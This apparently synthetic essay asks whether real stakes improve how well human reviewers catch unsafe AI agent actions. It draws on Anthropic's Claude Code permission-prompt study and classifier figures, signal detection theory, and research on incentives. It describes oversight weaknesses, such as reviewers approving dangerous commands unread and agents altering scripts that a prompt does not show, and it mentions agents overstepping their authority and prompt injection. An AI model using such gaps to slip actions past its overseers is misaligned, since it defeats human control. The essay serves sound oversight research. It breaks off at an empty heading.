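# Do real stakes change how well people catch unsafe AI actions?

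## What is missing from a study in which nothing is at stake?

In human oversight of AI, a person, here called the reviewer, checks what an AI system produces or does and has the power to stop it. Oversight matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files and using websites, because an agent can delete a database or publish a password before anyone reads about it. Companies and researchers therefore want to know how often reviewers stop unsafe actions, meaning those that would cause serious harm or go beyond what the system had authority to do. Most measurements come from test environments in which missing a danger has no consequences for the reviewer. The question here is whether those measurements also apply to reviewers who have something to lose.

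Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent, illustrates the difficulty well. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user a permission prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the action, approve it and stop further prompts for that kind of command, switch to automatic review, or refuse. Refusing without a comment usually halts the work. In automatic review, or "auto mode", a second AI model, called the classifier, judges the agent's actions in the user's place.

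Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two kinds of review. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the experimenters were measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval could do no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed and the dangerous command never ran.

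Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also published the number of cases in which the person and the classifier disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

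With this many testers, chance could have moved the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, so there is little doubt that review in this setting was poor. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random. If people who click quickly tended to meet it later, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers missed the command, because about five in six missed it even near the start.

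Anthropic was justifying its decision to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and it framed its testing as a comparison with "an average user clicking through prompts". In the blog commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode beats constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic's commercial interest is no reason to doubt the count of 143, but it helps to explain the design, which is much better suited to showing what people do by habit than what they can do when they try.

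### Catch rates, false alarms and rare dangers

The 13.6% is a catch rate, the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer stops or reports. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the figure can mislead without the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe actions that the reviewer wrongly stops or reports. In a browser game where players approve or deny an agent's commands, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*).

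Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that the company's classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The classifier works in two stages. The first stage, which is told to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions on its own but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Human reviewers face a similar trade-off, depending on their threshold (how suspicious an action must look before they raise an alarm).

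There is no figure for how often the testers refused safe prompts, so the published numbers don't establish whether the 5% catch rate late in a session reflects any ability to spot danger. People also refuse prompts for other reasons, such as the agent doing something pointless. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused safe prompts about as often, the 5% catch rate is barely above what one would see from people who could not tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If they almost never refused safe prompts, the 5% reflects a few people who did spot the danger.

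Prevalence, the share of reviewed actions that are unsafe, also affects how a reviewer behaves. In Anthropic's study, a tester whose dangerous command came as the fifty-first prompt had already seen fifty harmless ones. Just under 2% of the prompts up to that point were unsafe, so someone who approved every prompt would have been right 98% of the time. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew that the game was about threats. Wauters cautions that such commands are rare in daily work. Anthropic's study is more realistic in this respect, and its testers had no more warning than a developer normally gets.

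### Would the testers have caught more on their own code?

When nothing is at stake in a study, an approval doesn't show whether the tester missed the danger or saw it and didn't mind. The vendor recorded only whether the tester approved the command, so a tester who never read the prompt counts the same as one who read it, saw that it was dangerous, and approved it anyway because the environment existed only for the study. The second tester made no worrying mistake, since nothing of value was in danger and a refusal would only have delayed the task. Anthropic does not report asking testers afterwards what they had noticed, so we can't tell how many of the 910 approvals were of each kind.

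There are decent grounds for expecting people to review better when the stakes are real. When Anthropic studied how its own employees use Claude, they reported actively supervising and checking its work, especially when the stakes were high, and engineers said they handed over tasks that were low-stakes or easy to verify. If people ration their attention like this, they will give the least to a test environment. Anthropic's advice also supports this expectation. In its March post, the company conceded that moving to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In its August announcement, it still recommended that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the results of the tester study taken at face value, because adding a tester's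 review to the classifier's would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. The advice makes much more sense if a person with a live system to protect reviews differently from a paid tester.

That is still only an expectation. The employees described their own habits, and people can supervise closely, or believe they do, without catching more unsafe actions.

Real stakes might instead make little difference, if reviewers miss unsafe actions for reasons that more effort can't fix. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research on permission prompts in which displaying a request did not ensure that users understood it, and repeated warnings drew less attention over time. It also cites evidence that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. It isn't obvious that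 these problems would go away when developers work on their own code. Caring more helps a developer who doesn't understand a command only if it leads them to look it up. Habit may be just as hard to change, since people don't decide to stop reading prompts. Real projects also have deadlines, so a reviewer can lose something by stopping the agent as well as by letting it run.

Most of the 1,053 testers' misses were probably failures to read the prompt or to take it seriously, the kinds of failure that higher stakes are most likely to reduce. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, which counts against lack of understanding as the main cause, at least if the testers had the skills of working developers. (Anthropic's announcement calls them "professional testers" in its text, but the chart caption that Willison reproduces has "paid developers".) The main cause might be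 quite different for a subtler command that looks routine unless the reviewer knows the system well.

Repeating the experiment on people's own projects would not settle whether real stakes make a difference, because developers also know their own code. They know which folder holds the only copy of the customer records, so a command that touches it will look wrong to them even if it would look ordinary to a stranger. If they caught more unsafe actions, familiarity could be the reason. There was also little evidence from real work. As late as October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reported that no earlier work had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents during development.

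Real stakes might change the 13.6% human catch rate in Anthropic's comparison, but they give no reason to revise the classifier's 89%, because the classifier has nothing to gain or lose. The human rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match it. The case for auto mode as a default could therefore survive quite a large effect of stakes, though it would still need the missing false alarm rate. The 13.6% is much weaker evidence of how well people can review an agent's actions, and even a doubling would matter a good deal for that estimate.

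### Four things that "stakes" can mean

Stakes are whatever the reviewer, or someone the reviewer cares about, gains or loses from the decision. Different kinds of stakes could affect behaviour quite differently, and it is easy to say that a study "had incentives" without saying which kind.

The weakest incentive is pay for taking part. A flat fee gives participants a reason to turn up and finish, and perhaps a slight reason to finish quickly, but no reason to read a prompt carefully. The 1,053 testers were at least paid for taking part, but Anthropic does not give the terms.

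In an incentivised study, pay or some other outcome depends on performance. Pay for performance ties the money to the quality of the decisions, for example with a bonus for each dangerous command caught and a deduction for each safe one blocked. Even if the testers had some bonus, it could not have encouraged them to catch dangerous commands, because they did not know that anyone was counting how many they caught. A bonus for the coding itself would, if anything, have drawn their attention away from the prompts. An experimenter who rewards people for catching unsafe actions has to tell them that such actions may appear, and that warning alone may make them more alert.

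A reviewer may also have to justify an approval to a manager, client or colleague, even when no money is at stake. The testers had little, if any, of this accountability. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more conscientious in general, but they had every reason to think the evaluation was about their coding. Anthropic does not mention anyone they would have had to justify an approval to.

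Finally, the study carried no risk of real harm to anything the reviewer values, such as their own files, their employer's customers or a stranger's safety. Possible harm affects a decision only through the reviewer's belief that it could happen, so a staged danger that people took for real might have the same effect. But the testers knew that they were working in a test environment and not in their own codebases.

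At work, different kinds of stakes tend to occur together. A developer who approves the deletion of a production database loses the data, has to explain the loss, and may also lose their job. An experiment that adds a small bonus to a laboratory task reproduces only one kind of stake, and a null result would be little evidence about the others.

### Why the number matters beyond one product

Human catch rates also matter for AI safety more widely. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system, including its human reviewers, would hold if the system acted against its operators' wishes. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a list of AI safety research priorities from July 2026, includes methods for monitoring untrusted, more capable systems with a combination of people and weaker, relatively trusted AI systems. To estimate how safe such a combination is, a developer needs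 to know how often the people in it catch unsafe actions. A rate measured with testers who have nothing at stake may be too low, and the developer may give up on a safeguard that would have worked. The rate may also be too high if the participants were expecting trouble in a way that staff on a routine shift are not.

The same document describes a similar problem with AI models, which can now often detect that they are being tested. This makes the results less trustworthy, and one of the document's priorities is evaluations that models cannot distinguish from real settings. The testers in Anthropic's study knew from the start that they were in a test.

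## How could higher stakes change what a reviewer catches?

A developer may catch more dangerous commands on a live project than in a test because they read more of the prompts. They may also be quicker to refuse anything odd, which stops more safe commands too, or they may have stopped skimming and started trying commands out on a copy of the files. High stakes can also make a developer catch less, if worry about the outcome distracts them from the command. These four effects would each show up differently in the data, but researchers can't distinguish them by the catch rate alone.

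Researchers usually use signal detection theory to separate how well people can detect a problem from how readily they raise an alarm. The theory grew out of engineering work in the 1950s on detecting signals in noisy communication channels, and researchers have since applied it to baggage screening, medical images and, more recently, human oversight of AI.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a single number can represent how suspicious a command seems to a reviewer. Unsafe commands tend to produce higher numbers than safe ones, but a legitimate clean-up script may look suspicious because it deletes hundreds of files, and a harmful command may look like routine maintenance. The number can also vary for the same command because, as Landy explains in the textbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, an item can produce a different internal response each time the same person sees it.

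Over many commands, the numbers form two overlapping distributions, one for safe commands and one for unsafe ones. In the standard version of the theory, both are bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's discrimination, or d' ("dee-prime"). If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can't tell safe from unsafe. If d' is 2, a reviewer who saw one safe and one unsafe command side by side would pick out the unsafe one about 92% of the time.

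Reviewers see one command at a time and set a threshold on the scale of suspicion. The catch rate is the share of the unsafe curve above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the safe curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To catch more unsafe actions without more false alarms, a reviewer needs curves that overlap less, which means a higher d'.

An experimenter can work backwards from the two rates. The calculation converts each rate into standard deviations with the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, written z:

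$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders further tests when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and raise a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cut-off of 2%, the figures might be 95 and 50. Since d' is between 1.6 and 1.7 at both cut-offs, the radiologist would catch 15 more of every 100 cancers while being essentially no better at reading mammograms.

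The same calculation shows that the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study of Claude Code testers establishes little about their ability. Their d' was about 0.8, which is poor, if they refused 3% of safe prompts, but about 2.0 if they refused only one in a thousand. Their overall accuracy would not be enough to determine their ability either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that evaluations of AI-assisted decisions usually report accuracy or agreement with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people require.

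### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common unsafe actions are and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose a reviewer looks at a command and judges that it is unsafe with probability q. Raising the alarm brings the value of a catch with probability q and the loss from a false alarm with probability 1 − q. Letting the command through brings the value of a correct pass with probability 1 − q and the loss from a miss with probability q. Raising the alarm is better when q × (value of a catch + loss from a miss) exceeds (1 − q) × (value of a correct pass + loss from a false alarm).

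The remaining step is to separate what the reviewer knew beforehand from what the command itself revealed. By Bayes' rule, the odds q/(1 − q) equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of unsafe actions, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this level of suspicion is for an unsafe action than for a safe one, or the height of the unsafe curve at that point divided by the height of the safe curve. The reviewer should therefore raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

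$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{value of a correct pass} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a catch} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this rule to people who check AI-assisted work for errors. The best threshold on the scale of suspicion is d'/2 + ln(β\*)/d', measured from the centre of the safe curve.

Suppose that d' is 2, that 1% of actions are unsafe, and that each correct decision earns $1 and each error costs $1. The payoff fraction is then 1 and β\* is 99, so the reviewer should stop an action only if it looks at least 99 times as typical of unsafe actions as of safe ones. That threshold catches about 10% of the unsafe actions. If instead a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and correct decisions earn nothing, the payoff fraction is 1/99, which cancels the 99-to-1 odds that an action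 is safe. β\* falls to 1, and the same reviewer should catch 84% of the unsafe actions.

| d' | Payoffs | β\* | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Unsafe actions caught, of 100 | Safe actions stopped, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | A miss costs 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 1,571 |
| 3 | Equal | 99 | 49% | 0.12% | 49 | 12 |
| 3 | A miss costs 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 93% | 7% | 93 | 661 |

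The reviewer in the first two rows has the same knowledge, evidence and ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Only the change in threshold raises the number of unsafe actions caught from 10 to 84, and catching 84 also means more than 1,500 needless stops in 10,000 actions. The 10% catch rate is close to the testers' 13.6%. A fairly competent reviewer who thought a miss no worse than an interruption would do about as badly as the testers did, and would be making the right decisions by that standard.

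The testers had even less reason to refuse. They had nothing to gain from a catch or lose from a miss, so the bottom of their payoff fraction was close to zero. As it approaches zero, β\* grows without limit, and the best policy is to approve everything. In real work, targets are rare, which justifies a high threshold, but they are also dangerous, which justifies a low one. Landy describes this conflict for airport baggage screeners and radiologists.

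### Why a bigger bonus is not the same as a dangerous job

Multiplying every payoff in the first row by 100 means that a correct decision earns $100 and an error costs $100. The payoff fraction is still 1, so the best threshold doesn't change and the best catch rate is still 10%. A larger bonus for accuracy can therefore raise the best achievable catch rate only by leading the reviewer to work harder or check differently. It might also help people find the best threshold, since a badly placed one now costs them more. If a hundredfold bonus makes no difference in an experiment, that doesn't show how people behave in a job where a miss is a catastrophe and a false alarm is a nuisance. To imitate that job, the experimenter has to penalize misses more than false alarms.

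Some evidence suggests that people's thresholds follow relative payoffs. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* reports that models of how people adjust their thresholds from trial to trial fit the data better after two changes, one of which made the long-run threshold depend on relative rather than absolute reward rates.

The argument assumes that all the payoffs grow together, including the non-monetary ones. Suppose a reviewer dislikes halting the agent needlessly as much as losing $2. With the $1 payoffs, this dislike doubles β\* to 198 and halves the best catch rate to 5%. With the $100 payoffs, it barely affects β\*, and the best catch rate returns to almost 10%. So a larger bonus can shift the threshold a little by outweighing a reviewer's reluctance to interrupt, but it will not bring the catch rate near 84%.

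### People move the threshold too little

This theory describes what reviewers should do. In experiments that make one answer more probable or more valuable, people typically move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism, and the finding goes back to the 1960s.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured the shortfall in 319 people recruited online. Participants saw two squares of dots for less than a third of a second and judged which held more. In some blocks, correct answers earned three points on one side and one point on the other, and the points counted towards a cash bonus. The best response was to move the threshold about 0.7 standard deviations in favour of the better-paid side, but the median participant moved it only 0.2 to 0.3. When a cue indicated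 that one side was three times more likely to be correct, participants moved about three quarters of the way to the best threshold, compared with roughly a third of the way for rewards.

This imbalance would hurt reviewers of AI agents, because the dangers they look for are rare and missing one can do serious harm. If a reviewer with a d' of 2 raised the threshold by three quarters of the amount that a 1% prevalence justifies, but lowered it by only a third of the amount justified when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they would catch about 52% of dangerous actions, instead of the 84% they would catch with both adjustments made in full. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the original results, which come from a dot-counting task with odds of three to one, and Landy notes that the effects of probability and payoff do not always add up as the theory predicts. Still, it suggests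 that even real and lopsided stakes may produce only part of the improvement that the formula predicts.

In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) compared how people respond to imaginary harm and to real money. Students studied computer-generated figures so alike that they could barely recognise them later (d' was about 0.15). In one version, the students imagined they were on a security patrol and the figures they had studied were dangerous suspects. In some blocks, the instructions stressed that no suspect must get through. In the paid version, every correct answer earned 10 cents, and in the corresponding blocks each miss cost 20 cents and a false alarm cost nothing. Because the students could barely tell studied figures from new ones, the sensible policy in those blocks was to call nearly every figure familiar.

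Few students did anything so extreme. They missed nearly 30% of the studied figures when money was at stake and slightly over 30% on the imaginary patrol, a difference that could easily be chance. When the experimenters told them after each answer whether they had been right, misses in the paid version fell to about 20%. Their ability to tell studied figures from new ones stayed the same throughout. Twenty cents is a very small stake, but boredom with giving the same answer is unlikely to explain errors that lost people money. Kantner and colleagues conclude that people rely too heavily on the evidence in front of them, even when it is nearly worthless, instead of following a simple rule about which mistake to avoid.

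Feedback sometimes made students miss more suspects. In the first version of the patrol, only 30% of the figures were suspects, and students who received feedback had a miss rate about ten percentage points higher than students who did not, apparently because they had learned that most people were innocent. The effect reversed when the experimenters made half of the figures suspects.

A study needs both known safe and known unsafe actions to detect a threshold change, because it must measure false alarms as well as catches. If both rates rise and d' stays the same, reviewers are flagging more actions but are no better at telling safe from unsafe. Asking reviewers to rate their confidence, say on a five-point scale, gives more information than a yes or no, because each point works as a separate threshold and the experimenter can trace how catches trade off against false alarms. The number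 of unsafe actions each person sees also matters. Anthropic's testers each saw only one, so every individual catch rate was either 0 or 100%, and the formula for d' gives infinity for both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a small correction to the counts and, better still, an estimate across several items.

### More effort

Higher stakes could lead a reviewer to read a larger share of the prompts or spend longer on each one. These changes have different effects and are easy to confuse in a study.

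Suppose a reviewer reads one prompt in five and approves the rest unread. On the prompts they read, they catch 84% of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 16% of safe ones, which gives a d' of 2. Over all prompts, those rates fall to 17% and 3%, and the apparent d' is only 0.9. An experimenter would conclude that the reviewer could hardly tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If real stakes then made the reviewer read every prompt, the apparent d' would rise to 2 without any change in skill. To detect this, the experimenter would need a record of which prompts the reviewer read, either from eye tracking or from making them click to reveal the command.

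Longer inspection increases d' by moving the curves apart. If every look at a command gave independent evidence, d' would grow with the square root of the number of looks, so raising it from 2 to 3 would take a little over twice as many looks. With equal payoffs and 1% prevalence, that would raise the catch rate at the best cutoff from 10% to 49%, with seven more false alarms per 10,000 actions. Real looks are not independent, because someone who rereads the same three lines of code will mostly form the same impression again.

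Time alone is a poor measure of effort. *On the temporal dynamics of reward utilization in dual-task situations* describes experiments in which people did two tasks in quick succession and could earn a reward for fast and accurate work on the first. Rewards reliably made them faster on both tasks, but the effect on errors varied between experiments. A motivated reviewer might likewise get through prompts faster while reading them just as carefully. A study of effort therefore has to record time spent, prompts read and both error rates.

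### A different method

A reviewer with something to lose may also check a command instead of relying on impressions. If the command deletes old log files, for example, they can run it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask for a list of the files it would remove, or look up an option they don't recognise. These checks can raise d' much more than studying the prompt for longer, because they provide evidence that the prompt doesn't contain.

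When a reviewer can check a command before deciding, the size of the stakes matters as well as their ratio, because checking costs the same however much is at risk. Suppose that a command has a 2% chance of being unsafe, that approving an unsafe command costs $1,000, and that refusing a safe one costs $10. The expected loss is $20 from approving the command and $9.80 from refusing it, so a test that settles the question for $2 worth of the reviewer's time is the best choice. If the stakes were a hundred times smaller, as they might be in a laboratory study, the expected losses would be 20 cents and 9.8 cents, and the $2 test would not be worth running. A study with small payments can therefore miss a method that the same people would use every day at work, and so can a study with large payments if its software only lets reviewers approve or refuse.

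Anthropic's two-stage classifier gives a rough idea of what a second check can add. From the error rates that the company published, the first stage alone has a d' of about 2.9, and the two stages together about 3.6. The full system misses more dangerous actions than the first stage does, so someone who looked only at catch rates would think that the second stage had made it worse. (These figures are approximate, because the test of the full system included few dangerous actions.)

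To detect whether higher stakes change how reviewers check actions, experimenters have to log what reviewers do between the prompt and the decision, then compare error rates for actions that reviewers tested and actions that they judged by eye. They also need a rule for counting reviewers who refer the decision to someone else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats a refusal as a false alarm if the action breaks no written rule, and recommends taking any doubts to whoever has the authority to decide. If a study counted these referrals as refusals, reviewers who used good judgement would appear overcautious.

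### Pressure

Stakes can also make a reviewer worse. Psychologists call it choking when a large reward or an audience impairs a skill that people normally have. If a reviewer choked, d' would fall as the stakes rose, even though the reviewer took as long as before or longer. Moderate stakes might help and very high ones harm, so a study with only two levels of stakes could miss this effect. Detecting it would require at least three levels, ideally with the same people tested at each.

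Measured d' could fall under pressure even if reviewers' perception were unharmed. Zheng and colleagues found that measured d' dropped somewhat when people had to hold a threshold away from the neutral point. One explanation is that people can't keep such a threshold steady, and an unsteady threshold lowers measured d' just as poorer discrimination would. If a reviewer's true d' is 2 and their threshold varies between actions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured d' will be about 1.8.

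Anxiety may also affect a person's threshold without affecting how well they can tell two things apart. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) reanalysed an experiment in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high tone. Participants with clinically significant anxiety or low mood could hear the difference about as well as the others, with a d' of 3.5 against 3.6. The healthy group moved its threshold a third of the way to the best position, but the group with anxiety or low mood did not, on average, move towards it. The study compared different people rather than the same people under more or less pressure, so it only hints at how a frightening decision might affect a calm reviewer.

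The effect of a deadline is easy to confuse with choking. A developer who approves a doubtful command because the release is due in an hour may be thinking clearly. The deadline makes a false alarm more harmful, which raises the best threshold for flagging a command. The hit and false-alarm rates would then both fall while d' stayed the same.

### When trying harder cannot help

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection and assesses it by whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and whether the overseer can notice them. If any of these conditions isn't met, extra motivation does little to improve detection.

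Higher stakes may not help if the evidence is out of view. A permission prompt to run the test suite shows the command but not the contents of the script it starts. If the agent has altered that script, the prompt looks the same as usual, so reading it more carefully won't reveal the change, though opening the script might. Reviewers may also lack the skill to recognize an unsafe action, and wanting a bonus won't give them that skill before the next prompt. And if the agent acts within seconds unless someone intervenes, the time for inspection is fixed, and effort can only improve how people use it.

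In all of these cases, the reviewer can still change the threshold. When d' is 0, the reviewer cannot tell safe commands from unsafe ones, so the best policy is either to approve everything or to stop everything. If 1% of commands are unsafe and correct decisions earn no reward, the reviewer should approve everything when a miss is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and stop everything when it is more than 99 times as bad. High stakes can therefore be a good reason to refuse or refer every command of a kind the reviewer cannot judge.

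People seem to find this hard to accept. In a final experiment, Kantner and colleagues sent students on the security patrol without first showing them any suspects, telling them the equipment had broken down. The students had nothing to recognise, but their instructions still made clear which mistake to avoid. They made only modestly fewer of the critical errors than on the ordinary patrol.

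## Does paying for accuracy improve judgement?

Money is the easiest kind of stake to add to an experiment. Economists generally expect people to think harder, and so give better answers, when they are paid for accuracy. Psychologists generally expect volunteers to try fairly hard anyway, and think that many mistakes persist despite extra effort. Paying a company's reviewers bonuses for good decisions could improve their judgement if the economists are right, but would mostly make reviews slower if the psychologists are.

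Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, compared 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. When it did help, the gain tended to come from paying a little instead of nothing, and multiplying the payment by 2, 4 or 20 did not produce similar gains. Camerer and Hogarth did not choose the studies at random, and they invite readers to treat the paper as an informed essay. They also tallied results instead of pooling the data, so an experiment too small to detect a modest benefit counted as showing no effect.

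Paying for accuracy often narrowed the spread of answers even when the average didn't change, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. This could matter in oversight. Suppose ten reviewers see equal numbers of dangerous commands. Nine catch half of theirs and the tenth approves everything unread, so the team catches 45%. If a bonus makes the tenth reviewer as careful as the others, the team still catches only 50%, a gain that would probably go undetected in a small study. But before the bonus, that one reviewer accounted for 18% of the dangerous commands that got through.

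Extra effort also helps with some tasks much more than others. In one experiment from the review, by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for in a company's books. Some earned a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each check they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the five best performers. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks on average, against 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When people only had to recognise the checks on a list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. People can search their memory for longer, but extra effort does little to make an item on a list look familiar. Reviewing an agent's command probably involves both recall and recognition. A bonus seems more likely to help when a reviewer has to think of what could go wrong than when they can recognise a dangerous command at a glance.

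### Knowledge, effort and the task

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results with three terms from the economics of production. Labour is mental effort, which money can increase. Capital is what a person already knows, including facts, skills and tricks for solving problems. Production is how effort and knowledge must combine to give a good answer on the task. People build capital over years of education or practice, so a payment offered at the start of a one-hour experiment can buy more labour but hardly any capital.

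An agent might propose a command that copies a folder of new web pages over a company's live site. One option in the command deletes every file on the site that isn't in the new folder, including customers' uploaded photographs. To catch the danger, a reviewer has to read as far as that option and know what it does.

Suppose reviewers read half of such commands to the end, and 80% of experienced reviewers and 20% of inexperienced ones know the option. The experienced reviewers would then catch 40% of these commands and the inexperienced ones 10%. If a bonus makes everyone read every command to the end, the rates double to 80% and 20%, so the same extra reading adds 40 percentage points for the experienced group and 10 for the inexperienced group. Teaching all the inexperienced reviewers about the option would help them more than the bonus, because they would catch 50% while still reading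 only half of the commands to the end.

Effort can sometimes make up for a lack of expertise. A reviewer who doesn't recognise one of a command's options could copy the two folders involved, run the command on the copies and see which files disappeared. That might take an hour, while an expert would know how to list the files due for deletion and could finish in a minute. Strong incentives can also backfire on people with little expertise. An inexperienced reviewer who badly wanted the bonus might start refusing every command that mentions deletion.

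The framework is loose, as Camerer and Hogarth admit, and it can explain almost any result after the fact. More usefully, it predicts that pay will do little for tasks that nearly everyone can already do or that nearly nobody can. The review includes examples of both. When people had to repeat four-digit strings with a small change, higher pay made their pupils widen, a sign of effort, but did not improve their accuracy, which was already 88%. In a notoriously difficult bidding problem, real money made the bids more varied but no better.

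### A month's income for the right answer

Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to think that very large payments would work where small ones had failed, but hardly anyone had tried them on errors of judgement. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested them in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover bonuses of more than a typical student's monthly income. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two questions of a different type, with a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer. One of these two questions, picked at random, determined the payment. The typical student had an income of 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000.

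The questions covered four well-known errors:

- **Base-rate neglect** is the tendency to ignore how common something is. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, a woman with a positive result has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most people guess far higher. The students saw one problem of this type with probabilities and another with counts of people and a diagram.
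- **The card problem**, or Wason selection task, asks which of four cards a person must turn over to check a rule. One version used numbers and colours. In the other, the student had to enforce the drinking age in a bar.
- **The cognitive reflection test** uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
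- **Anchoring** is the pull of an irrelevant number. Students generated an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated something unrelated, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each question. This table, calculated from Enke and colleagues' regression results, shows what they gained from the extra time on the tasks with a simple right or wrong answer.

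| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Correct, no bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 157 | 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 303 | 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as counts | 369 | 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card problem, abstract | 175 | 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
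| Card problem, in a bar | 106 | 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |

In the anchoring task, students took 24% longer with the large bonus, but the arbitrary number influenced their estimates just as much. Each one-point increase in that number raised their estimates by about half a point.

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection is too large to attribute to chance. For the abstract tasks, the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points from the hundredfold increase in pay. The evidence is weaker for the more natural versions, where the true gain could be as much as 18 points for the base-rate problem and 14 for the card problem. The margins of error for these estimates may be a little too narrow, because the experimenters assigned bonuses to whole sessions but calculated the margins as if they had assigned them to individuals. The no-bonus figures are also less reliable, because students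 always answered those questions first and any difference could come from practice as well as pay.

Disbelief in the money doesn't explain the result. The laboratory has a policy of never deceiving participants, about two thirds of them later recalled the exact bonus, and the large bonus made them work longer. But the extra time helped very little. Within each pay level, an additional minute on a question was associated with roughly one additional percentage point of accuracy. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which a student either finds or doesn't. The bat-and-ball question is different because the tempting answer is easy to disprove. A 10-shilling ball and a bat costing 100 shillings more come to 120 shillings.

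Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and another 25% with the large one. More than half of the predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true figure, and nine in ten of those were too high. The similar intuition that developers would review commands much better on their own projects may also be too optimistic.

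Reviewers of AI actions can face a similar base-rate problem. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, and that an automatic monitor flags 80% of the unsafe actions and 9.6% of the safe ones. A flagged action then has about a 7.8% chance of being unsafe, the same probability as in the example of the woman with the positive test. A reviewer who neglected the base rate would overestimate this chance and stop too many safe actions. If the Nairobi results carry over, even a bonus of a month's pay for accuracy would not correct the error.

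### Which tasks respond to pay

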